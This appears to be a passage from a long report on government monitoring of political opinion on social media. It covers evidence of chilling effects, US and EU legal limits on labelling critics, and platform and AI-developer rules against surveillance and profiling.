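The study's main strength is that it recorded the behaviour of readers who didn't know anyone would analyse it. But page views can't show who stopped reading or why, and people may be more cautious about posting under their own names than about looking something up.

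### Experiments and other reasons for silence

Experiments are better at establishing causes. In 2016 Elizabeth Stoycheff ran one to test how monitoring interacts with the "spiral of silence", the tendency of people who think they are in a minority to keep their views to themselves. Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media* says she asked whether people who know that the government is monitoring them will still speak out on important political issues. She recruited about 250 people online and reminded a randomly chosen group about government surveillance. She then showed everyone an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State and asked how willing they would be to react to it. The reminder made people less willing to speak when they thought that most others disagreed with them, especially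 if they considered the surveillance justified.

Because the choice was random, the difference can be attributed to the reminder. But participants only said what they would do about an invented post, minutes after reading about surveillance. In real life the effect might wear off as people forget, or grow as they hear of arrests. *Privacy and the Panopticon* (2019), a follow-up by Stoycheff and three colleagues, also measured intentions.

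People may keep quiet about politics because they fear either the government or the reactions of people around them. When Pew Research Center asked Americans about the Snowden story, those who felt that their co-workers agreed with them were about three times as likely to say they would join a conversation about it at work. Of the 14% who would not discuss the story in person, only 0.3% were willing to post about it on social media. A student who stops posting about Gaza may be avoiding an argument with classmates, and a researcher who only counted posts couldn't distinguish that from fear of the government.

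### The unions' survey

The survey in the 2025 lawsuit is much closer to the subject, because people whom the monitoring might affect reported how they had responded to it. The UAW, the Communications Workers of America (CWA) and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) each surveyed its members. The questionnaire described government monitoring of noncitizens' posts for views such as criticism of the Trump administration or support for Palestinians. Members who had not already heard of this saw no further questions. The others reported whether they had changed their social media activity as a result.

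| Union | Had heard of the monitoring | Changed their activity | Noncitizens among them | Noncitizens who changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAW | 770 | 471 (61%) | 257 | 217 (84%) |
| CWA | 126 | 41 (33%) | 9 | 4 (44%) |
| AFT | 1,008 | 332 (33%) | 54 | 43 (80%) |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represents the unions, announced the UAW and CWA results as percentages. It said that over 40% of the CWA's noncitizens had changed their activity, which amounts to four people.

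In the UAW, 384 people had held back from posting at least once, 178 had removed posts and 122 had deleted accounts. One member on a student visa "un-liked" every tweet about Palestine. Some members also stopped attending rallies, and one told the unions that the monitoring had deterred them from reporting a wage theft claim.

These percentages can't be applied to all union members. The UAW has nearly a million active and retired members, about 120,000 of them in higher education, and just over 1,000 responded. People who had changed their behaviour, or who were angry about the monitoring, had more reason to answer. Counting only people who had heard of the monitoring is sensible, because others couldn't have reacted to it, but it also raises the percentages. Among everyone who responded, 18% of CWA members and 20% of AFT members reported a change. The answers are also self-reports, with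 no record of anyone's posts before and after to check them against. If respondents told the truth, at least 264 noncitizens in three unions changed what they did online because of the monitoring.

The U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York objects that the results don't show what respondents understood the monitoring to be, or what they had intended to say but didn't. The government's lawyers also point out that 254 of the 471 UAW members who changed their behaviour were citizens, whom the monitoring did not cover, and suggest that these people misunderstood it. Some may have, but 453 of the 471 said they feared for themselves or for people around them, and 275 of those had noncitizen international students in mind. A citizen who understood the monitoring could still remove a photo of a protest to protect a noncitizen friend.

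The chilling effect of the monitoring is hard to separate from that of the arrests. In March 2025, before a trip abroad, one UAW member removed everything about Palestine from their accounts, citing specifically the detention of Mahmoud Khalil and other graduate students. Khalil, a Palestinian activist and green-card holder, was among the first people the government arrested. The government's lawyers say no surveillance technology or screening programme identified any of the three green-card holders whose cases the unions describe. If so, some members may have been reacting to arrests that had little to do with automated monitoring.

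Fear depends on both the chance that officials will notice a post and what they might do about it. The arrests made the consequences look worse, and reports of AI reviewing tens of thousands of accounts made detection seem more likely. The survey can't separate these two effects. Penney's study offers some evidence that awareness of surveillance can deter people without arrests, because the Snowden documents revealed surveillance, not arrests of Wikipedia readers, and traffic still fell.

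### Has speech dried up?

Defenders of monitoring can reply that there is as much criticism of the government online as ever. The survey gives them some support. Two thirds of the CWA and AFT members who knew about the monitoring had not changed their activity, and some UAW members, mostly citizens, said it had prompted them to do more for the union.

The total number of critical posts is fair evidence against the claim that monitoring has silenced the whole country, but it is a poor measure of the effect on a small group. Suppose people write a million critical posts a day and noncitizens write 20,000 of them. If half of the noncitizens' posts disappeared, the total would fall by 1%, which is probably less than it varies with the day's news. If angry citizens also wrote 10,000 extra critical posts, the total would not fall at all.

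A better test would follow the same people over time. The State Department extended its social media checks in stages, from student and exchange applicants to H-1B workers in December 2025 and further visa categories on 30 March 2026. Researchers could recruit volunteers from each group and compare their political posts, deletions and removed likes before and after each date. If H-1B workers posted less from December while people in categories not yet covered did not, news of arrests could not easily explain the difference, since both groups would have seen it. The volunteers' data would be a list of noncitizens and their political posts, so it would be safer for each person to run the count on their own device and send only the totals.

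The chilling effect can distort measurements of public opinion. If opponents of a policy stop posting because they fear being listed, opposition will appear to fall, and hand-labelling the remaining posts can't correct for the missing ones. A health agency that keeps no names may therefore get worse data because another agency records them.

### Why an inaccurate system can chill too

People decide whether to post based on what they believe about monitoring, and they rarely know its error rates. Participants in Stoycheff's experiment reacted to a reminder of surveillance, whether or not any software was monitoring them. A system that barely works, or one that officials have announced but not built, could therefore deter people from posting as effectively as an accurate one until people found out.

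Mistakes also give more people a reason to keep quiet. With the classifier from the earlier examples, a post opposing the policy has an 80% chance of being flagged and a neutral post about it has a 10% chance, so even someone who wants to share a headline or rebut a rumour has to worry. If the classifier's specificity were 0.999 instead of 0.9, a neutral post would have a one in 1,000 chance, and only opponents would have much to worry about. A classifier that flagged posts at random would make every post on the subject equally risky, so the only protection would be to avoid the subject.

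Accuracy also chills speech, because committed critics have more to fear from a classifier that catches 95% of their posts than from one that catches 30%. If people learned that most flags were wrong, they might also expect officials to ignore the flags. A poor classifier may therefore deter fewer outspoken critics than an accurate one, but more people who are only loosely involved.

A vague target has much the same effect as low specificity. One UAW member stopped sharing fundraisers supporting Palestinians from groups such as Doctors Without Borders and the Red Cross, and another held back from posting about healthcare. Neither subject plausibly indicates hostility to the United States, but nobody had told these members where the limit was, so they stayed well away from it. A published definition would let people like them post more freely, but it would not help people whose lawful opinions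 it covered.

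## Legal limits on public bodies

People could learn from a published definition which opinions a government is looking for, but the law determines whether it may look for them at all. American courts mostly examine what officials did to someone because of an opinion. European data protection law applies earlier, when an official records an opinion with the person's name.

### Viewpoint discrimination

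The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to penalise speech because of the view it expresses, a practice lawyers call viewpoint discrimination. A city may ban all loudspeakers outside a hospital at night, but a court would almost certainly strike down a ban on only those used to criticise the mayor. The First Amendment does not protect threats, so police may arrest someone who writes that he will burn down an office over a mandate. Prosecutors may also use lawful speech as evidence. In Wisconsin v. Mitchell (1993), the Supreme Court let them use a defendant's words to show why he had chosen his victim.

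A stance classifier labels speech by viewpoint. Officials clearly may not punish citizens on the basis of those labels. The law is much less settled on whether officials may compile the labels, and on how far noncitizens can rely on the First Amendment when the penalty is deportation.

The main ruling on noncitizens came in AAUP v. Rubio, the case in which Peter Hatch testified about the Tiger Team. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued in March 2025, and Judge William Young of the federal court in Massachusetts ruled on 30 September 2025, after a two-week trial. He found that officials had pursued a policy of arresting, detaining and deporting noncitizen students and academics who joined pro-Palestinian protests, to chill such speech, according to *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, a page by the Knight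 First Amendment Institute, which represents the professors. He also held that noncitizens lawfully in the country have the same free speech protection as citizens, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*.

In January 2026 Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. He also imposed an unusual sanction, under which the court would presume retaliation if the government changed the immigration status of a noncitizen who had belonged to either association during the case. The appeals court has suspended the sanction, but Young refused in March to suspend most of his judgment, so the ruling against the policy appears to remain in force.

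The government appealed in February 2026 to the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of New England. The professors appealed too, and the Knight First Amendment Institute has asked the court to block the policy permanently. Government lawyers filed a further brief, *Government's Response and Reply* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), on 29 October. Both sides have finished their written arguments, but the court has not yet set a hearing date.

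Another judge has since ruled on the immigration statutes themselves. On 28 August 2026, in a case brought by Stanford University's student newspaper, Judge Noël Wise held that deporting foreign students for their speech is unconstitutional (Spitalniak, 2026, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*). The ruling covers the provisions that Rubio had relied on, according to FIRE's *Federal court rules the statutes the Trump admin used*. An earlier U.S. District Court order identifies these provisions as the government's authority for cancelling student visas and starting deportations.

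On 4 December 2026 the Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Justice Department, reached the opposite conclusion in the case of Mohsen Mahdawi, a Columbia University student and green-card holder who had protested against the war in Gaza. The board accepted that he has First Amendment rights but held that deporting him for lawful speech does not violate them, according to the ACLU's *Mohsen Mahdawi Appeals Deportation Order Based on Lawful Speech* (2026).

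The board is not an independent court, and a federal appeals court can review its decision. But the government can cite Harisiades v. Shaughnessy (1952), in which the Supreme Court let it deport noncitizens for past membership in the Communist Party. If the appeals courts follow that case, the government could lawfully deport a green-card holder because of a stance label, even though it could not lawfully deny a citizen a parking permit for the same reason.

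On 14 July 2026, a judge in Washington temporarily blocked a State Department visa policy presented as a measure against censorship. The judge thought that a coalition of researchers who study online falsehoods was likely to show that the policy unlawfully targeted people for their views and their work on content moderation, according to Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy*.

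### Who can sue over monitoring

These rulings all concern actions officials took against people, such as cancelling a visa. Anyone challenging the monitoring itself must first show standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy.

Laird v. Tatum (1972) makes it hard to challenge monitoring in court. After the riots of the late 1960s, the US Army gathered information on civilians' political activities, partly by sending agents to public meetings, and stored some of it in a computer. Activists sued, arguing that the programme discouraged people from speaking. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they had no standing. The majority held that people who fear a monitoring programme must also show a specific harm that it is doing to them or threatens to do. Under that rule, the unions' survey of members who had stopped posting would not be enough by itself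 to give the unions standing.

The requirement to show an injury is harder to meet when surveillance is secret. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), lawyers and journalists who often spoke to people abroad challenged a wiretapping law. They lost by five votes to four because they could not prove that the government would intercept their calls, and only the government knew whom it was targeting. The majority also held that they could not create standing by spending money on precautions. The requirement has a sensible purpose, since without it anyone who disliked an intelligence programme could ask a judge to supervise it, but it also makes the most secretive programmes the hardest to challenge.

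The Supreme Court was more receptive in April 2026. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed donor information from First Choice, a network of anti-abortion pregnancy centres. The justices ruled unanimously that the centres could sue in federal court before the subpoena was enforced, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight* (2026). *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, 2026) explains that issuing the subpoena was already an injury because it would deter donors from associating with the group.

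The unions suing over Catch and Revoke cited the ruling within days. In *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, the government's lawyers, Clayton and Jude (2026), replied that the ruling helps the government. New Jersey had singled out one organisation for investigation, and the justices contrasted this with Laird, where people objected to the mere existence of a programme. Clayton and Jude argue that the unions are like the activists in Laird because they can't name a member whom Catch and Revoke has targeted.

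Clayton and Jude's brief disputes the complaint's accounts of anonymous union members. One feared losing a citizenship application, but had made one account private and deleted another, which the brief describes as the opposite of obeying a demand for public profiles. A retired member said the programme had changed their union activity, but according to the brief it is unclear whether they ever used social media. Another had held off applying for immigration benefits, but the brief notes that the unions had not said this person planned to apply before the programme began. Clayton and Jude also argue that the complaint contradicts itself by claiming that the government was monitoring all visa holders by August 2025 while describing the State Department extending its checks that December.

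The government also relied on three provisions of immigration law that restrict lawsuits over deportations. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, Hasan, Poirot and colleagues (2026) replied for the unions that the lawsuit challenged surveillance and threats that come before any deportation. One of the unions' lawyers, Lisa Femia, had told The Intercept (2025) that it was the first lawsuit against the surveillance programme itself. Clayton and Jude exploit a weakness in the unions' reply. The unions defined the programme to include visa cancellations and other action against individuals, so an order stopping it would stop some deportations.

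On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case. He held that the unions have standing to sue for their own injuries and on behalf of their members, and that the immigration provisions do not bar him from hearing the case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. Because a judge at this stage assumes that a plaintiff's plausible allegations are true, the order does not establish that the government monitors every visa holder, or that such monitoring is unlawful.

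The ruling may still matter for the evidence it brings out. Plaintiffs who get this far can usually demand documents and question officials under oath. The public knows as much as it does about the Tiger Team largely because Young let the professors' case go to trial. The unions could now ask which software the government uses, whether it labels stance and whether anyone has measured its errors.

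### The Privacy Act

Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974, two years after Laird. It forbids federal agencies to keep any record of how a person exercises First Amendment rights, unless a statute or that person expressly authorises the record, or the record is "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity". A label stating that a named woman opposes a mandate is clearly a record of this kind, but a statement that 20% of posts oppose it is not, because it describes no individual.

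The Act defines an individual as a US citizen or permanent resident. It therefore protects Mahdawi and Khalil, who hold green cards, but not the students and workers on temporary visas who make up most of the people at risk from Catch and Revoke.

The exception for law enforcement covers much of what ICE does, and courts disagree about how long it lasts. In Garris v. FBI (2019), the federal appeals court for the western states ordered the FBI to delete a 2004 memo about the editor of an anti-war website because the FBI could not show that the memo was still relevant to any authorised investigation. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., had ruled in 1996 that an agency may keep a record it was entitled to collect, even after the investigation ends. If ICE opened a file on someone whose post looked like a threat but turned out to be a joke, a court in California would probably order it to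 delete the notes on that person's politics, and a court in Washington, D.C., probably would not.

The clause is hard to enforce. Agencies can exempt law enforcement files from the Act's right of access, though not from the ban itself, so a person may have no right to learn that an illegal file on them exists. To win damages, a person must prove that the agency broke the rule intentionally or wilfully. In FAA v. Cooper (2012) the Supreme Court limited those damages to financial losses, so someone who suffers only fear or embarrassment gets no money.

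### What a privacy impact assessment requires

The E-Government Act of 2002 requires a federal agency to carry out a privacy impact assessment before it buys or develops technology that collects identifiable information about the public. The agency describes what it will collect, why, whom it will share the data with, what choice people have and how it will keep the data secure. A senior official reviews the assessment. The agency then publishes it if practicable, but can withhold sensitive parts.

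The statute does not require the agency to measure error rates, consult the public, get outside approval or drop a project because the risks are high. An agency could comply fully by accurately describing its classifier, even if the classifier is wrong about 93% of the people it flags.

The assessments still provide useful information, as reporters found with ICE's 2025 assessment of its online protective work. Critics and ICE's own privacy staff can also hold the agency to the limits described in that document. But someone whom ICE searched outside those limits would struggle to sue on that basis. In 2019 the appeals court in Washington ruled that EPIC, a privacy group, lacked standing to challenge the government's failure to publish adequate assessments before adding a citizenship question to the census.

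In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress go further and bar any law enforcement agency that receives federal money from buying or using AI for sentiment analysis of whole populations' online speech. The ban would cover ICE and also local police, who are outside the Privacy Act. But "sentiment" doesn't describe much of what the group fears, so a supplier could argue that a stance classifier falls outside the ban. The ban might also miss the Tiger Team, which started from a list of names rather than a whole population.

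### Political opinions under European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, treats data revealing political opinions as special category data. Processing such data is illegal unless a listed exception applies. A ministry also needs an ordinary legal basis for handling personal data, which for official work is usually a law giving it the task. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, confirmed in 2023 that this basis is required even when an exception applies.

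The exceptions include explicit consent, a substantial public interest defined in law, and public health measures with legal safeguards. The exception most relevant to social media monitoring covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". A politician's signed post calling for a law to be repealed would normally qualify, but a photograph of a protester on a friend's account would not, because the friend published it.

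Software may be able to infer a writer's political views from a post that never mentions politics. The Court of Justice dealt with this kind of inference in C-184/20 (2022), a dispute over a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. The law required people who ran publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and the ethics commission published the declarations online, including partners' names, from which a reader could deduce someone's sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing data that allows such a deduction counts as processing special category data.

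The case was about sexual orientation, but the same article of the GDPR covers political opinions. One objection to reading the ruling broadly is that it could then extend to almost any personal data, since even a newspaper subscription or a postcode can indicate something about a person's politics. The objection is weaker for a stance classifier, because its purpose is to infer opinions.

In a case between Meta and the German competition authority (C-252/21, 2023), the Court held that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. An operator therefore can't avoid the ban by showing that its labels are often wrong. The Court also held that clicking a "like" button makes the information public only if the user has knowingly chosen settings that show the click to an unlimited number of people. Much of the evidence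 that Aldayel and Magdy used to recover stances, such as likes and follows, would therefore need checking account by account.

In C-446/21 (2024), Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, objected to the way Facebook used data about him to target advertisements. He had mentioned his sexual orientation during a public panel discussion, and the Court accepted that he might have made it manifestly public by doing so. It held that this did not entitle Facebook to gather other data about his sexual orientation from outside websites and apps and analyse it. The reasoning suggests that someone who publicly opposes a mandate has not agreed to let an agency build a profile from their other comments. The case concerned a company's advertising, though, and a government could argue that it has weightier reasons.

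The Court has come closest to addressing user-level inference of political opinions in another Austrian case, C-300/21 (2023). Austria's postal company had used an algorithm to estimate people's party preferences from social and demographic data. The company inferred that one man had a strong affinity with a particular party, which upset him, and he sued for €1,000. The Court held that a breach of the GDPR does not automatically entitle a person to compensation, but that the harm need not reach any threshold of seriousness. Claimants can therefore be compensated for distress that an American court would exclude from a Privacy Act award.

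### Police files and the Catt judgment

A separate EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, governs how the police process personal data. They may process data revealing political opinions only where strictly necessary and with suitable safeguards. In addition, a law must authorise the processing, someone's vital interests must be at stake, or the person must have manifestly made the data public. The directive forbids profiling that discriminates against people on the basis of such data.

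Officers must also distinguish, as far as possible, between facts and personal assessments. "Attended the demonstration on 4 May" is a fact, while "appears to post pro-Palestinian content" is an assessment. A stance label is also an assessment, so a police database that stored it the same way as a date of birth would be hard to defend.

National security work is outside EU law, but the European Convention on Human Rights still covers it. The European Court of Human Rights, which applies the convention in 46 countries including the United Kingdom, decided John Catt's case under the convention. Britain's Supreme Court had ruled against him by four votes to one in 2015. Lord Sumption, for the majority, reasoned that the police had recorded what Catt did openly in public, had not used intrusive methods and had good reasons for studying the protest group. The argument that posts may be monitored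 because they are public relies on similar reasoning.

The European judges unanimously disagreed in January 2019. They accepted that the police had good reason to collect information about the protests. But they objected to the police keeping entries on Catt, who had no record of violence and did not seem to fit the police's own definition of domestic extremism. The police had set no fixed limit on how long they would keep the data. They had also given too little weight to the fact that the data revealed political opinions, which call for greater protection. The government argued that deleting the entries would be a burden, but the judges were not persuaded.

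Under the judgment, a public body may be able to collect posts around a violent protest if it then deletes what it doesn't need, but keeping everything in case it becomes useful would be harder to justify. In Glukhin v. Russia (2023), the same court considered a case that began when police monitoring a public Telegram channel found images of a man demonstrating alone on the Moscow underground. The court found it likely that they had identified him with facial recognition. It held that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and freedom of expression, although the images were public.

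### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on others that it classes as high-risk. Two of its bans cover practices similar to stance classification, but only when the system uses biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. One concerns systems that infer emotions at work or in education, and the other concerns systems that sort people to deduce their political opinions. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines make clear that the emotion ban does not cover inferring emotions from written text. The Act therefore bans a program that guesses someone's politics from a photograph but not one that guesses it from 100 comments, even though the comments are probably better evidence.

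Other parts of the Act may apply, depending on what an authority does with the label.

| Use | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Counting stances without assessing individuals | Not on the high-risk list |
| Police profiling people from their posts while detecting or investigating crimes | High-risk |
| Helping officials to decide visa, asylum or residence applications | High-risk |
| Deciding who gets public benefits or essential public services | High-risk |
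| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of them | Banned since February 2025 |
| Scoring people's behaviour over time and treating them worse in an unrelated setting because of the score | Banned since February 2025 |

The high-risk duties address several weaknesses in ICE's procurement text. A supplier must test the system's accuracy and state it in the instructions, and the authority must appoint competent people to oversee the output. The supplier must design the system so that those people can stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which Schroeder and colleagues measured. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system.

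The duties for the listed uses do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review. The Act as adopted gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. It exempts systems used only for national security.

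A supplier can sometimes keep its system out of the high-risk class by showing that the system does only a narrow or preparatory task. The Act does not allow this for any system on the list that profiles people. An authority therefore could not avoid the duties by saying that its classifier only suggests names for an officer to check.

### A ministry that labels its critics

Suppose a health ministry introduces a vaccine mandate and buys a stance classifier to track opposition to it. At first it wants only a weekly percentage, so it collects a million posts, has the software label them, publishes the percentage, and deletes the posts and labels.

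In the United States, a health department could fairly safely count posts for and against vaccine mandates. It would need a privacy impact assessment if it collected account names. It would do better to remove the names as the posts arrive, because the Privacy Act's definition of maintaining a record includes collecting it. A critic who challenged the count in court would have difficulty establishing standing under Laird v. Tatum. In the EU, the GDPR would apply as soon as a ministry collected posts with account names, including pseudonyms that it could trace to a person. A post such as "I'm vaccinated, but mandates are wrong" reveals health data as well as a political opinion. A ministry with a legal duty to protect public health could probably justify the count if it assessed the risks first and removed the names early. The AI Act would add no further requirements.

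The ministry then asks for the names of the 10,000 most active critics, so that it can "understand the networks". In the United States the Privacy Act should stop this for citizens and green-card holders, because the health department is not investigating a crime and so would need a statute that expressly authorised the list. A critic with a student visa would not have this protection. If nobody on the list suffered consequences, a First Amendment claim would probably fail for lack of standing. A citizen could still ask the department for their own file, and the department would find it hard to claim the exemption that police agencies use, but the citizen would first have to suspect that the file existed.

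In the EU the ministry would have to show that it needs the names, and the weekly percentage is good evidence that it doesn't. It could argue that the critics had manifestly made their opinions public. That argument might cover the posts, but hardly the profiles built around them or the people the software had listed by mistake. The ministry would normally have to tell people that it held their data. The nurse who quotes a vaccine rumour to rebut it could demand her file and ask the ministry to delete it. She could also complain to the national data protection authority, which can inspect the system and order changes without proof of harm. Her rights would depend on how well that authority works. A parliament could also pass a law authorising the list, subject to the limits in Catt.

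American law would protect a critic much more strongly if the ministry used the list to refuse them a research grant. The critic would have an obvious injury and a straightforward case of viewpoint discrimination, if they could prove why they had lost the grant. Critics would find it harder to sue if officials had instead asked platforms to remove their posts. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), people whose posts about Covid-19 had disappeared lacked standing because they could not show that officials were likely to cause further removals. A European critic could challenge the refusal under the convention's protection of free expression and the GDPR's limits on decisions made solely by automated means. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing a score can itself be such a decision if someone else relies heavily on it, so having an official always approve the software's choices would not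 make the process lawful.

Finally, the ministry might send the list to the police and ask them to watch for violence. An American police or security agency could claim the law enforcement exception, but it would have to explain why 10,000 critics were pertinent to an investigation when most of them had threatened nobody. Police in the EU would have to show that each kind of data was strictly necessary and distinguish the critics from suspects. From December 2027, if they ran the classifier themselves to profile the people on the list, they would also be using a high-risk system.

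## Platforms, vendors and ways to hold them to account

A ministry that wanted to watch its critics would probably depend on private companies. Platforms such as X and Facebook hold the posts. Vendors collect and label them, as Amivero does for ICE, and may build their software on models from AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Any of these companies can refuse the work, and many have published rules about when they will do so. But a company's rules apply only to its own customers, and the company can waive or rewrite them.

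### What platforms allow

Developers usually get posts in bulk through a platform's API, which lets one program request data from another, and they must accept the platform's terms to use it. Under X's *Developer Agreement* (2025), they need written approval to use posts for surveillance, for monitoring protests or for profiling individuals by their political beliefs. They must tell X about every government customer, and may not supply posts to any whose "primary function or mission" includes surveillance or gathering intelligence. X's *Restricted use cases*, a guide for developers, is stricter. It prohibits surveillance by "any entity", with no mention of approval, and prohibits inferring a user's political beliefs. It allows aggregate analysis that stores no usernames or other personal data.

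Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, defines surveillance in its platform terms to include processing data about people, groups or events for law enforcement or national security. Its list of prohibited practices includes building a profile of any kind without the user's consent, though it does not mention political beliefs specifically.

| Use of posts obtained through the API | X | Meta |
|---|---|---|
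| Counting posts for and against a policy, without storing personal data | Allowed if otherwise lawful | Banned for police or security purposes; otherwise depends on the purposes Meta permits |
| Listing named critics | Banned without written approval | Banned without each person's consent |
| Alerting police to protests | Banned without written approval | Banned |
| Helping to decide someone's immigration status | Banned ("extreme vetting") | Banned |

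As written, these rules distinguish between counts and individuals much as Becker and colleagues did. Under them, a researcher repeating Aldayel and Magdy's experiment through X's API would seem to need written approval.

The platforms' rules on surveillance grew out of a scandal over Geofeedia, a Chicago company that sold police a way to search social media by location. In October 2016 the ACLU of Northern California published documents about the company, which had special access to data from Twitter, Facebook and Instagram. In its sales messages, Geofeedia boasted of covering the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, after a police officer killed Michael Brown. All three platforms cut off its access. Under pressure from the ACLU and two racial justice groups, Facebook and Instagram then banned the use of their data in surveillance tools, according to International Business Times' *Social Media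 Surveillance*. By 2018 Twitter also prohibited developers from inferring users' race or political affiliation.

### Whether platforms enforce their rules

When Facebook announced its ban on using its data for surveillance, it said it had already acted against developers of surveillance tools in the preceding months, according to TechRadar's *Facebook updates policy to prevent your data from being used for surveillance*. In January 2023 Meta sued Voyager Labs, which sells software to police, alleging that the company had used more than 38,000 fake accounts to collect data from over 600,000 Facebook users.

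Twitter was more lenient with Dataminr, an official partner that scans posts for breaking news. In 2016 Twitter stopped it from selling to American intelligence agencies, but in 2020 The Intercept reported that Dataminr had been sending police alerts about protests over the murder of George Floyd. Both companies denied that this was surveillance and described the alerts as news. An alert that a crowd is gathering on a particular street can be both news and surveillance, so the effect of a ban on surveillance depends heavily on who defines the term.

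Enforcement is also hard to check from outside. X can audit a developer once a year, or more often if it has reason to suspect a breach, but the agreement does not require it to audit anyone or to announce which exceptions it has approved. ICE's work statement reportedly names X among the platforms to be searched, and the public does not know whether X approved that use or whether it would count ICE as an agency whose mission includes surveillance.

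A vendor can also avoid the API by copying public web pages (scraping). X forbids this and threatens permanent suspension, which does little to deter a company with no account. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Facebook's and Instagram's terms did not stop the company Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out. Officials who read posts in a browser, as the Tiger Team's analysts may have done, don't use the API either.

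### The platforms' own political labels

Platforms have also inferred their users' politics themselves. In a 2018 survey, published in January 2019, Pew Research Center asked 963 American Facebook users to open the page where Facebook listed the interests and traits it had assigned to them for advertising. About three quarters had not known that the list existed. Facebook had given 51% a political label, such as "liberal" or "conservative", and 27% of those people, or about one in seven of everyone surveyed, said it described them poorly.

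Facebook's labels became less useful to advertisers in January 2022, when Meta removed options for targeting people by their interest in causes, organisations or public figures related to political affiliation. The change did not limit what Meta could infer. In 2023, Twitter published part of the code that ranks posts, and readers found categories marking authors as Democrats or Republicans. Twitter said it used the categories only to collect statistics, and deleted them from the published code. X's *Data processing legal bases* still lists "inferences about you" among the data that X may share with business partners if the user consents.

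The European Commission itself used people's interests as a stand-in for their political views in 2023, when it ran ads on X supporting a proposed law on scanning private messages for child abuse material. It excluded people whose activity suggested an interest in certain parties and politicians, including several on the far right. The EU's data protection supervisor ruled in December 2024 that the campaign had processed special category data illegally.

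### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, forbids platforms to show advertisements based on profiling that uses special category data such as political opinions. A platform therefore can't sell an advertiser an audience of people it has classified as opponents of a mandate. The ban doesn't cover inferring those opinions, which the GDPR governs, or using them to choose which posts people see.

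Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one feed that is not based on profiling. Every year they must assess the risks their services pose to fundamental rights, public debate and elections, take steps to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit. These include risks from how other people use the service, which seems to cover vendors harvesting posts to profile critics. But the platform writes the assessment, and may have little reason to look hard for misuse by its paying customers.

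The Act also gives outside researchers a right to data. They need it more than before because in 2023 Twitter ended the free access academics had relied on, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts. Meta now gives approved researchers access to its Content Library, on terms Meta sets. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

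The right is narrower than an auditor of monitoring software would want. Researchers who get X's data under the Act may use it only to study systemic risks in the EU, and generally may not share it outside their approved team. They could study how X's own systems treat political posts, but would find it harder to justify using the data to test a classifier that a police force had bought. The Act also does not require the force or its vendor to cooperate.

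### What AI developers forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibit classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, including profiling them or inferring sensitive attributes. This would rule out compiling a list of critics, but counting opinions without labelling individuals appears to be allowed. OpenAI also forbids automating high-stakes decisions in migration, policing or national security without human review. Human review is a weak safeguard if reviewers accept a model's suggestions as readily as they did in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment.

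Anthropic's rules are similar. Its *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* forbids, for example, tracking people's online activity without notice or consent and compiling profiles based on sensitive characteristics. In a 2025 revision, Anthropic restricted surveillance, tracking and profiling by law enforcement but allowed "appropriate back-office and analytical use". A vendor would no doubt describe a stance count as analysis, and might describe a list the same way.

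Anthropic's newest usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026. According to the *2026 Usage Policy update* (Anthropic, 2026), some of the policy's new examples come from surveillance misuse that the company had seen over the previous year, and most of the changes are clarifications. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, lists the reworded surveillance section among those that matter most to companies building on Claude, Anthropic's model. The policy also drops a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. Personalising a message usually requires a guess about what the recipient thinks, so campaigns may find individual stance labels more useful than before.

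In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, whose users were trying to build a tool for monitoring protests. *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes how they wrote sales pitches for a "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant", which would take in posts from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit. Its aims included finding calls to join demonstrations about human rights in China and passing them to the Chinese authorities. The users also asked ChatGPT to proofread claims that the findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

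OpenAI could not verify the claims or find out whether anyone had deployed the tool, and vendors exaggerate. It directly saw only people writing the pitches and debugging the code. Finding calls to protest also differs from stance classification, since an opponent might share the date of a march to warn people away. But a tool that finds these posts makes it much easier to list the protesters.

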